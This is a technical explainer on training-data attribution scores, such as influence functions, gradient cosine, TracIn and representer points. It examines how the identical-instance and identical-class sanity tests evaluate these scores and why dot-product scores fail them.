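# The Identical-Instance and Identical-Class Tests for Training-Data Attribution, and Where They Mislead

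## What attribution scores are meant to measure

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model, usually a classifier. Suppose a developer trains a neural network on fifty thousand labelled photographs, and the network then labels a new photograph "cat". An attribution method ranks the fifty thousand photographs by how much each one mattered to that answer. Developers use such rankings to look for mislabelled or maliciously planted data, and to show users which training examples mattered most to a decision.

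Many methods rank training examples by attribution score, and their rankings often disagree. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi et al., 2020) proposed quick sanity tests for ruling out bad methods. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) replied that the tests mislead. Much of the disagreement comes from the question of what a score should measure, which has more than one defensible answer.

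The $i$-th of $n$ training examples is $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, an input with its label, and the test point is $z_t$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. An attribution score is a number for the pair $(z_i, z_t)$.

### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct way to find out whether an example mattered is to delete it, train again and compare. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on $z_t$ is

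$$L(z_t, \theta_{-i}) - L(z_t, \theta),$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z_i$. If the loss rises, the example had been helping, and the literature calls it a proponent. If the loss falls, the example is an opponent. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe this as the oldest influence measure in their survey, with roots in the statistics of linear regression.

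Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate it with second-hand chairs. Four chairs in a shop weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm high. A straight line fitted to all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a fifth chair, which weighs 10 kg and is actually 100 cm high. A line fitted without the 3 kg chair predicts exactly 100 cm. Doing the same calculation for every chair, with squared error as the loss, gives the following results.

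| Chair left out | Prediction for the fifth chair | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 100.0 cm | −22.8 |
| 8.5 kg | 96.5 cm | −10.3 |
| 9 kg | 95.3 cm | −0.7 |
| 9.5 kg | 93.6 cm | +18.5 |

Which chair counts as most influential depends on whether scores are ranked by signed or absolute value. A signed ranking runs from the strongest proponent to the strongest opponent, so the 9.5 kg chair comes first and the 3 kg chair last. An absolute ranking ignores the sign and puts the 3 kg chair first. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, picked the 500 training points with the largest absolute scores when they checked their method against retraining. *Influential Instances*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, also uses absolute changes. Hanawa and colleagues take the largest signed value.

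For four chairs the exercise takes almost no computation. For $n$ examples it takes $n + 1$ trainings, one on the full data and one for each deletion. *Influential Instances* does this for a data set of 222 penguins, but points out that 1,000 examples at one day of training each would take almost three years. Randomness adds to the number of trainings, because two trainings on the same data with different random seeds give different models. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trainings, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the work. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, ran a leave-one-out check on GPT2-small, a modest language model. The check covered 50 deletions from a training set of 1,024 text sequences, averaged over 50 seeds, and took 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024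 sequences in the same way would take 51,250.

### Estimates that avoid retraining

Most practical methods therefore use gradients. The gradient $g(z) = \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$ gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter.

The influence function comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks. They give $z_i$ slightly more weight in the training loss, where a retraining would delete it, and work out by calculus how the best parameters shift. Per unit of extra weight the shift is $-H^{-1} g(z_i)$. Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it records how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Deleting the example amounts to a weight change of $-1/n$, and the chain rule converts the shift in parameters into a change in test loss:

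$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i, z_t) = \tfrac{1}{n}\, g(z_t)^\top H^{-1} g(z_i).$$

In words, this is the predicted rise in test loss if $z_i$ disappeared, allowing for how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place. (Koh and Liang's own formula is for adding weight, so it carries a minus sign.)

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes matched closely. Deep networks generally satisfy neither assumption. Hammoudeh and Lowd relay an argument by Bae and colleagues that on such networks the formula instead approximates the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to their current values. If that is right, even the score with the strongest causal basis measures something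 slightly different from what it was derived to measure.

Dropping the Hessian leaves Grad-Dot, the plain dot product of the two gradients:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z_i, z_t) = g(z_t)^\top g(z_i).$$

It is proportional to how far one small training step on $z_i$ would lower the loss at $z_t$. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives Grad-Cos:

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z_i, z_t) = \frac{g(z_t)^\top g(z_i)}{\lVert g(z_t)\rVert\,\lVert g(z_i)\rVert}.$$

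The cosine between two examples' gradients is high when both examples push the parameters in the same direction, regardless of the gradients' lengths. Hanawa and colleagues include two related measures. The Fisher kernel is the influence function with the Hessian replaced by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters. The relative influence function multiplies each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ and then takes the cosine, so gradient length has no effect here either.

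TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, keeps the training set fixed and follows the training run. In the idealised version each training step uses a single example, and that example gets the credit for whatever the step does to the loss at $z_t$. Added up over all examples, the credits equal exactly the total fall in test loss between the start and the end of training. Real training uses batches, and replaying every step is impractical, so the working version sums gradient products over saved snapshots of the model, known as checkpoints:

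$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z_t) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_k)^\top \nabla L(z_t, \theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ are the parameters at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The score estimates how much $z_i$ would have helped at $z_t$ if the model had taken a step on it at each checkpoint. Karthikeyan and Søgaard read it as an expected Grad-Dot, with the checkpoints as a sample of the states a model passes through.

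Representer points rest on an exact decomposition. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, separate the last layer of the network from everything below it, which turns an input $x_i$ into a list of features $f_i$. Two conditions must hold: training penalises large last-layer weights, with strength $\lambda$, and it has settled at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The network's raw class scores $\Phi$ for a test input then split into one contribution per training example:

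$$\Phi(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\, \frac{\partial L(z_i, \theta)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}.$$

Each contribution is a sensitivity $\alpha_i$ times a similarity, which is the dot product of last-layer features. The sensitivity has one entry per class and is large when the loss on $z_i$ would still respond strongly to a change in the output. Positive (excitatory) contributions raise the score for a class, and negative (inhibitory) ones lower it. These contributions describe the finished model and do not predict the effect of deleting an example, since deletion would change the sensitivities of all the others. Hammoudeh and Lowd classify the influence function, but not TracIn or representer points, as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

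Plain similarity needs no gradients. It compares descriptions $\phi(x)$ of the two inputs by negative squared distance $-\lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(x_t)\rVert^2$, cosine or dot product. Hanawa and colleagues try three descriptions: the raw input, the network's last hidden layer, and all its hidden layers concatenated. The score measures how alike the two inputs are under the chosen description. It does not use the training label, and with raw inputs it does not use the model either.

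### Loss, logit or probability

The leave-one-out effect above uses the loss, but it could use another measure. *Influential Instances* gives the general method, which is to choose a measure and take the difference in its value between the model trained with the example and the model trained without it. For a classifier, the obvious measures are the loss, the probability of a class, and the class's logit, which is the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

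The choice of measure can change how training examples rank. Suppose a model gives a test point's correct class a probability of 0.50. Deleting example A lowers that to 0.30, and deleting example B raises it to 0.75. B has the larger absolute effect on probability (0.25 against 0.20), but A has the larger absolute effect on the usual logarithmic loss (0.51 against 0.41), because the logarithm stretches differences at low probabilities. A signed ranking would be the same under both measures here, since the loss falls whenever the probability rises. Using logits can change even a signed ranking, because a deletion may raise the logit for "cat" and still make "cat" less probable if it raises the logit for "dog" by more.

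The sign of an attribution score can also depend on the test point's label. If the fifth chair were 90 cm high, every sign in the table above would flip, but the predictions would stay the same. Misclassified test points produce the same kind of reversal. Pruthi and colleagues note that representer points account for the prediction score, whereas TracIn accounts for the loss. An example that strengthens a wrong prediction is therefore excitatory under representer points but an opponent under TracIn. Hanawa and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling the test input with the model's prediction, right or wrong, so that a low loss always means agreement with the prediction.

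### Two meanings of "influential"

Koh and Liang ask a causal, counterfactual question: how would the predictions change without a given training point? Hanawa and colleagues instead study what they call similarity-based explanation, which shows the user a similar past case and its label, much as a person might justify a judgement by pointing to earlier experience. They distinguish this from explanations that look for harmful or irregular training examples, and say that different kinds of explanation need different metrics.

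The two aims often pick the same examples, but not always. In one experiment, Koh and Liang used logistic regression to separate handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training 7s were opponents of a test 7, meaning the test loss would fall without them. These 7s are so unlike the test image, in terms of what the model has learned, that training on them lowers the probability the model gives to the test image being a 7. If the Hessian is left out of the formula, every training 7 counts as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative.

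The aims also call for different scores when the training set contains duplicates. If it has several copies of an image, deleting one is likely to change nothing, because the remaining copies have the same effect on the model. Each copy's leave-one-out effect is therefore near zero, even though together the copies may determine the prediction. A value near zero is the right answer to what one deletion would do, but Pruthi and colleagues count it as a defect of asking about deletion. A similarity score would put all the copies at the top. A causal measure can allow for duplicates by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the training data, as the Shapley value from game theory does. With $n$ examples that means training $2^n$ times, which *Bergson* (2026), a paper describing a software library for attribution, calls infeasible for even tiny data sets.

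Gradient scores do not fit neatly into either of the two aims. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines resemblance through an intervention. It considers a parameter change just large enough to change the output for input $x$ by a small amount, and measures how much the output for $x'$ changes as a result. If both outputs change by the same amount, the two inputs are nearly indistinguishable to the network. To first order, the change in the output for $x'$ depends on the dot product of the two gradients, and the cosine is the normalised form of that product.

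Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the output rather than the loss, because the loss brings in the training criterion. On noisily labelled data, the loss gradients remaining at the end of training also point in random directions. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, as Hanawa and colleagues use them, are based on loss gradients, so they depend on the label. Both kinds of score describe a further small step from the finished model, whereas the leave-one-out effect describes a different training history. Using either score as a stand-in for the leave-one-out effect is a substantial assumption for deep networks.

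An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model depends on, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader. Pixel similarity can be plausible without being faithful, since it returns the same look-alikes for a trained network and an untrained one. Citing the harmful 7s is faithful but not plausible, because the model's loss does depend on them, but most people shown a 7 as evidence against another 7 would suspect a bug.

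### Judging a score without the true effect

If the causal aim is the right one, the obvious way to grade a method is to compare its scores with measured leave-one-out effects. This takes too much compute for most models of interest, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard doubt that the measured effects are stable enough to serve as a standard. Evaluators have instead turned to groups of training examples. In the procedure described in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), they draw random subsets of the training data, retrain the model several times on each with different seeds, and correlate the measured changes with those predicted by the scores.

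This needs far fewer trainings than one per example, but it relies on adding up individual scores to predict a group's effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The evaluation built into *Bergson* still uses hundreds of retraining runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) presents ways to reduce the compute such checks need, chiefly by correcting for training noise and for the bias from using a limited number of subsets.

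For models too large to retrain many times, *Bergson* offers a proxy test that plants synthetic facts in the training data and checks whether the scores retrieve the texts that logically entail a given answer. This avoids repeated retraining, but it measures how well the scores find supporting texts rather than how removing those texts would change the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not guarantee better retrieval, since the retraining results are noisy. Comparisons based on removing examples can also be skewed because some methods favour the test point's own class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore lets methods choose examples for removal only from that class.

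A test that needs only the ranking and the class labels is appealing because it requires no retraining and works on any model for which someone can compute the scores. But it has to rely on a property that every sound score must have, whatever the true effects are.

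## The case for the two tests

Hanawa and colleagues derived that property from what people expect of an explanation that cites past cases. Their paper has two versions. *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation*, the first version, from June 2020, presents the identical-instance and identical-class tests as sanity checks that any valid score should pass. The second, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, covers only similarity-based explanation. It drops the instance test and keeps the class test, but gives a different argument for it.

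### The two definitions

Let $D$ be the training set, $R(z, z_t)$ the attribution score of a training example $z$ for a test point $z_t$, and $\hat y_t$ the class the model predicts for the input $x_t$. As before, the test point's label is the predicted class, so $z_t = (x_t, \hat y_t)$.

The identical-instance test takes a training example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ that the model classifies correctly, so that $\hat y_i = y_i$, and uses it as the test point. The score succeeds at that point if

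$$\arg\max_{z \in D} R(z, z_i) = z_i,$$

which means that no other training example scores higher than the example itself. The condition on correct predictions keeps the two copies identical. If the model took a training photograph of a dog for a cat, the test point would be the photograph with the label "cat", while the training set holds the same photograph with the label "dog". The stored example would then speak against the prediction.

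The identical-class test takes any test input, and the score succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{z \in D} R(z, z_t) = (\bar x, \bar y) \implies \bar y = \hat y_t.$$

The identical-class test applies even when the prediction is wrong. If the model labels a new photograph of a dog as a cat, the top-ranked training example must be a cat, because the user wants an explanation of the answer the model gave. Both definitions use the signed ranking, so only the strongest proponent matters.

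The argument for the instance test is based on an analogy with human memory. People who meet a problem they have already solved recall the earlier solution. Similarly, when a model correctly classifies an example it was trained on, that example is the obvious one to cite. The class test is for new inputs, where the model has no earlier solution to recall and has to generalise. Hanawa and colleagues assume that generalising draws on examples of the same class, so that a prediction of "cat" comes from what the model learned from cats. Each argument includes a claim about how trained models work, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard dispute both claims.

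### How the scores did

Hanawa and colleagues trained a model on a random part of a dataset, drew 500 test points, and scored every example in that part against each test point. They ran this procedure ten times. The success rate is the share of the 500 test points that met the test's condition. In the June 2020 version, a scoring method needed a success rate of at least 0.5 on every dataset to pass a test. The published version describes the set-up as follows:

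| Dataset | What the model classifies | Classes | Training examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | Logistic regression, convolutional network |
| CIFAR10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 5,000 | Logistic regression, convolutional network, MobileNetV2 |
| TREC | Questions, by the kind of answer they want | 6 | 2,726 | Logistic regression, recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) |
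| AGNews | News items, by topic | 4 | 6,000 | Logistic regression, recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) |
| Vehicle | Vehicles, from 18 measurements | 4 | 423 | Logistic regression, three-layer network |
| Segment | Pieces of images, from 19 measurements | 7 | 924 | Logistic regression, three-layer network |

That makes thirteen combinations of dataset and model. The models are small, with 2.2 million parameters in MobileNetV2 and between about 1,000 and 27,000 in the other networks.

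In the June 2020 version, five scores passed both tests. The influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot failed both.

We learn little from the instance test about several of the scores that passed it. Scores based on distance or cosine pass trivially, as Hanawa and colleagues point out, because an input's distance from itself is zero and its cosine with itself is 1, so no other example can rank above an exact copy. Only scores built on unnormalised products can fail the test, because another example can outscore the copy by having a larger norm.

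The class test is harder to pass by construction. Applying the 0.5 mark to the rates in the published version again leaves five scores: Grad-Cos, and distance and cosine computed on either the last hidden layer or all hidden layers. Relative influence reached at least 0.69 everywhere except on CIFAR10, where its rates of 0.12 and 0.13 were close to the 0.10 expected from picking training images at random. Grad-Dot exceeded 0.5 in nine of the thirteen combinations but fell to 0.26 with MobileNetV2 and 0.30 with the MNIST network.

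The influence function's results depend on the model. On neural networks its success rate never rose above 0.39, and on MNIST, CIFAR10, AGNews and Segment it did about as well as a random pick. With logistic regression, which has the convex loss that the derivation assumes, it passed 0.5 on four of the six datasets and reached 0.86 on TREC. Broken assumptions may explain some of the failures on neural networks, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because logistic regression also scored only 0.26 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR10. Hanawa and colleagues attribute the failures to a few training examples with very large gradients, which unnormalised products rank at the top for almost any test point.

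An example from AGNews shows what a failure looks like to a user. The recurrent network correctly classified the headline "some people not eligible to get in on google ipo" as science and technology. The influence function's top training example was "matching wits on politics", which the dataset labels as sports. Grad-Cos returned "google responds to google news china controversy", which is from the right class and about the same company. Plain distance between the raw inputs, which ignores the model, did at least as well, returning "insiders get rich through google ipo".

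Success on the class test also doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Logistic regression classified only 35% of CIFAR10 images correctly, yet Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos both had a success rate of 1.00 on it. For the nearly two thirds of test images that the model got wrong, both scores selected training examples from the incorrectly predicted class, as the test's definition requires.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about influence. Hanawa and colleagues did not run the influence function or the Fisher kernel on MobileNetV2, because inverting the matrices took too long, so the poor results for these scores come from logistic regression and very small networks. For CIFAR10, they first trained each model on the full training set, because accuracy dropped sharply without this stage, and then continued training on the 5,000 images that the scores ranked. The scores therefore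 never ranked most of the images that shaped the model. This matters a good deal if the aim is to find the image on which the prediction most depends, though it hardly matters if the aim is to find a similar image to show a user.

The pass mark is also much looser than the definition, which requires the class test to hold for every test point. Last-layer distance passed on the Vehicle data with a rate of 0.72, even though more than a quarter of its explanations were of the kind that Hanawa and colleagues call nonsensical. Only Grad-Cos came close to meeting the definition, with a lowest rate of 0.97.

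### The 2021 version: a minimum for plausibility

The published version has three tests. Adebayo and colleagues devised the first, the model randomisation test, in 2018 for saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction. The other two are the class test and a variant of it, the subclass test, in which the classes have hidden subdivisions. Hanawa and colleagues treat the randomisation test as a minimum requirement for faithfulness, and the class and subclass tests as minimum requirements for plausibility.

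The randomisation test ranks the training examples twice for the same test input, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters are random. It then computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. A high correlation means the explanation would be much the same whatever the model had learned. Scores on raw inputs have a correlation of exactly 1 and fail. Distance and cosine over all hidden layers also fail, with correlations of almost 0.8 on MNIST. All the gradient scores pass, including the influence function.

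| Score | Randomisation test | Class test, average | Subclass test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Distance, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Relative influence function | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
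| Grad-Dot | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product, raw input | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |

Hanawa and colleagues conclude that only Grad-Cos did well on all three tests. For similarity-based explanation, they recommend Grad-Cos and say people should stop using the scores that did badly.

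The randomisation test is a weak test of faithfulness. A score that returned random numbers would pass it, because two random orders are uncorrelated. The threshold for passing is also rather lenient, since both last-layer scores passed with correlations of about 0.6 on the Segment data. So the table shows only that Grad-Cos depends on the model in some way, not that it reflects what the model depends on. The gradient scores differ mostly on the two plausibility tests.

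The defence of the class test is now about users. Hanawa and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. An explanation that supports "cat" with a picture of a dog looks logically broken, so the user will conclude that the model is making errors, even when its prediction is right, and will eventually ignore the model. Tohoku University (2021), where some of the team worked, wrote in a press release that users would not be convinced if told that a picture of a dog was the reason for calling another picture a cat.

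This argument is stronger than the one from 2020 because it no longer needs a claim about how models generalise. Even if a network did rely on a dog to recognise a cat, a user might still reject the explanation. But the argument rests on a claim about people, and the experiments include no people. Their success rates come from comparing class labels. Algorithm aversion is a reaction to seeing an algorithm give wrong answers, and the argument further assumes that a strange explanation for a right answer has the same effect. That assumption is plausible for a layperson looking at pictures of cats and dogs, but less obvious for a developer trying to find out why a model confuses the two.

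### Ten examples instead of one, and classes within classes

A user may trust a prediction more after seeing several supporting cases. The top-$k$ identical-class test therefore requires each of the $k$ highest-ranked training examples to have the predicted class. With $k = 10$, this is much stricter than the original test. If each of the ten examples independently had a 90% chance of having the predicted class, the score would pass at only about 35% of test points.

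Grad-Cos still did well, with success rates between 0.84 and 1.00. The influence function's best rate was 0.24, on TREC with logistic regression, and its rate was 0.01 or less on every neural network. The top-10 results also separate scores that look similar on the single-example test. Last-layer distance fell from 0.99 to 0.95 on the MNIST network but from 0.75 to 0.30 on the CIFAR10 convolutional network. A user who saw ten supporting images for a prediction by the CIFAR10 network would usually find at least one from the wrong class.

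The identical-subclass test asks whether a score can go beyond the labels. Hanawa and colleagues randomly assign the original classes of a dataset to two new classes, A and B, and train the model to tell only A from B. Writing $s(z)$ for the original class of an example, the test requires

$$\arg\max_{z \in D} R(z, z_t) = \bar z \implies s(\bar z) = s(z_t).$$

This time the test points are ones the model classifies correctly. If A happens to include cats and frogs, a frog is a bad explanation for why a cat belongs to A, even though both have the same training label.

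One objection to the requirement is that a frog may be a reasonable precedent for a cat if the question is whether something is an animal. Hanawa and colleagues reply that some users will accept the frog because they see what the two have in common, but not all users group things the same way, and an example from the same subclass should satisfy everyone. They also group classes at random, because a sensible grouping such as animals and vehicles would favour whichever scores happened to suit it.

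Any faithful score would fail if the model had learned only A and B, and nothing about cats and frogs. To check, Hanawa and colleagues plotted the networks' internal representations in two dimensions. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC and vague ones for CIFAR10 and AGNews. Grad-Cos's subclass rate was also higher where the clusters were clearer. It was 0.97 or higher on MNIST and at least 0.81 on TREC, but 0.65 and 0.72 on AGNews and between 0.39 and 0.54 on CIFAR10. Some of Grad-Cos's failures may therefore be due to the models.

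MobileNetV2's hidden layers held information about CIFAR10 subclasses that Grad-Cos missed. Cosine over all hidden layers found the right subclass 71% of the time, compared with 54% for Grad-Cos. The table's averages don't show this gap because the hidden-layer scores cover only the seven neural networks (logistic regression has no hidden layers), while the Grad-Cos scores cover all thirteen combinations. On the seven networks alone, the all-layer cosine averages 0.74 and Grad-Cos 0.72. The reason to prefer Grad-Cos on subclasses is then the randomisation test, which the all-layer cosine fails.

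The two variants can be combined into a test that requires all ten top examples to come from the right subclass. Grad-Cos reached 0.86 and 0.87 on MNIST, but no score exceeded 0.20 on the harder CIFAR10 or AGNews data. If passing this test were a minimum requirement, no similarity-based explanation would be acceptable for the CIFAR10 and AGNews models, which suggests that the test is better for comparing scores than for ruling them out.

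### Copies with one word changed

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) used the idea behind the instance test in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They assumed that if a test point is very similar to a training example, that example should be its most influential one. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model much larger than the networks in the earlier experiments, on each of two text datasets. From SST they used 6,920 sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. From MNLI they used 10,000 pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

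They made each test point from a training example by copying it exactly, adding a random token (a word or piece of a word) at a random place, removing a random token, or replacing a random token with another from the vocabulary. For MNLI, they changed both sentences of each pair. The table gives the percentage of test points for which the original training example ranked first, with SST before the slash and MNLI after it.

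| Score | Exact copy | Token added | Token replaced | Token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, last hidden layer | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 66.5 / 36.7 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | 67.3 / 38.1 |
| Grad-Cos | 95.9 / 92.5 | 95.9 / 92.5 | 95.9 / 92.5 | 65.3 / 32.8 |
| Relative influence function | 95.8 / 92.5 | 95.9 / 92.5 | 95.8 / 92.5 | 65.0 / 32.6 |
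| Dot product, last hidden layer | 0.73 / 1.30 | 0.73 / 1.30 | 0.73 / 1.30 | 0.47 / 3.49 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Representer points | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.01 / 0.0 | 0.04 / 0.01 |

The split is about as sharp as it could be. Distances and cosines nearly always recover the original, while unnormalised products almost never do. On SST, 0.01% of 6,920 sentences is about one sentence. Looking further down the list hardly helps, since the influence function had the original in its top ten for only 0.34% of exact copies on SST. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the same explanation as Hanawa and colleagues: a few training examples with very large gradients take the top places whatever the test point. (Their text lists Grad-Cos among the scores that fail for this reason,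 but their own figures show that it is Grad-Dot.)

The experiment extends the earlier finding to a larger model and a different kind of data. However, the gradient scores covered only BERT's last linear layer, to save computation, so the result does not show how the influence function would behave if computed over the whole network. For exact copies, the high scores of distance and cosine are as trivial here as in Hanawa and colleagues' instance test. The two gradient cosines fall short of 100%, even though the cosine between two identical gradients is always 1. One possible reason is that the test points include training examples that the model gets wrong. If such a test point is given the predicted label, its gradient differs from that of the stored example. Hanawa and colleagues' requirement that predictions be correct would exclude these cases.

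Changing a token should make the test more informative, since distance and cosine no longer succeed automatically. But adding or replacing a token barely changes the figures from those for exact copies, while removing one cuts Grad-Cos from 92.5% to 32.8% on MNLI. This is odd, because replacing a token also removes the original. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not explain the difference, and until someone does, the results for removed tokens are weak evidence about how well any of the scores work on near-copies.

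### What failing a test rules out

Hanawa and colleagues warn in the broader impact statement of their paper's June 2020 version against using their tests to reject new methods that serve a different purpose. In the published version, they add that the tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility.

The warning fits the plausibility argument of 2021 better than it fits the name "sanity check", which implies that a score that fails is broken for every use. Someone searching for mislabelled data, for instance, has good reason to want a score that picks out training examples whose labels disagree with the prediction, so a low success rate on the class test is no reason for them to give up the influence function. The success rate also doesn't show how well the influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect, because neither test compares a score with the result of retraining.

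## How the form of a score decides the result

Whether a method passes or fails depends in large part on the formula of its score. Some formulas let a training example get the highest score simply because its vector is long, while others would pass no matter how little the model had learned. A few lines of algebra are enough to tell these two kinds of formula apart.

### Why long vectors win

The influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot are all dot products. If $\phi(z)$ is a list of numbers describing an example, each of them has the form

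$$R(z_i, z_t) = \phi(z_i)^\top \phi(z_t).$$

For Grad-Dot, $\phi(z)$ is the gradient $g(z)$. For the influence function it is $H^{-1/2} g(z)$, and for the Fisher kernel it is $F^{-1/2} g(z)$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. (The factor $1/n$ in the influence function multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.) Using $H^{-1/2}$ requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. The loss of a neural network rarely does, so in practice people add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ (damping). For TracIn, $\phi(z)$ is a single long vector that joins the gradients from all checkpoints, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\eta_k}$.

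A dot product is two lengths times a cosine. Suppose $z_i$ is the training example that ought to come first and $z_j$ is some other one. The cosine for $z_i$ is at most 1, so its score cannot exceed $\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(z_t)\rVert$. If the score of $z_j$ is above that ceiling, $z_j$ wins. Dividing both sides by $\lVert\phi(z_t)\rVert$ gives the condition that Hanawa and colleagues use to explain the failures:

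$$\lVert\phi(z_i)\rVert < \lVert\phi(z_j)\rVert \cos(\phi(z_j), \phi(z_t)).$$

In general this condition is sufficient but not necessary, since $z_i$ may score below its maximum. When $z_i$ is a copy of the test point, its cosine is exactly 1, so it scores lower than $z_j$ if and only if the condition holds.

If a test point has the vector $(1, 0)$, its copy in the training set scores $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$. A training example with the vector $(2, 5)$ scores 2 and ranks above the copy, although its cosine with the test vector is only $2/\sqrt{29} \approx 0.37$, an angle of 68 degrees. For a test point with the vector $(0, 1)$, the same example scores 5 and the copy scores 1. One training example with a long vector can therefore rank first for test points whose vectors are at right angles to each other.

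This mechanism causes the failures that Hanawa and colleagues attribute to a few very large gradients. On their convolutional network for CIFAR10, Grad-Cos also repeatedly ranked certain training images first, but these had small gradients and came first only for test images of their own class.

In logistic regression with two or more classes, the length of an example's gradient depends on its residual and its input. The model computes a raw score $w_c^\top x$ for each class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and let $r = p - e_y$ be the residual. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is $r_c x$, so the full gradient is $r x^\top$ and its length is $\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. An example therefore has a long gradient when the model gets it badly wrong or when its input contains large numbers.

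The instance test uses only correctly predicted examples, which tend to have short gradients. Suppose a two-class model gives one training example a probability of 0.99 for its label, and gives another example with the same label only 0.10. Their residuals are 0.01 and 0.90, so if the inputs are equally long, the second gradient is 90 times as long as the first. When the test input is a copy of the first example, Grad-Dot ranks the second example above the first whenever the cosine between the two inputs exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Two images of handwritten digits nearly always have a higher cosine than that. One badly misclassified example per class could be enough to make Grad-Dot fail the test for almost every example in that class that the model has learned well.

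The results are consistent with this. Grad-Dot's success rate on the instance test was never above 0.11. With logistic regression, it scored 0.00 on CIFAR10 and 0.04 on TREC, but 1.00 on both in the class test. The scores can differ this much because an example that outranks the copy can still have the right label.

A dot-product score can fail the instance test, but it doesn't always. The dot product over all hidden layers found the copy every time on MobileNetV2, but only 39% of the time on the MNIST network. The result depends on how much the vectors differ in length compared with how much they differ in direction. Over MobileNetV2's last hidden layer alone, the dot product had a success rate of 0.00 on the instance test and 1.00 on the class test, probably because the last-layer vectors of a class all point in nearly the same direction, so the longest one has the highest dot product with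 every member of the class.

### Dividing the length out

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) introduces relative influence to stop the influence function from returning the same outliers for many predictions. In its two-dimensional illustration with a straight decision boundary, one outlier was the most influential training example for a whole region of inputs, and five other high-loss examples were the most influential for the rest. Relative influence selects the training example that can change the test loss most within a limit on how much the model as a whole may change.

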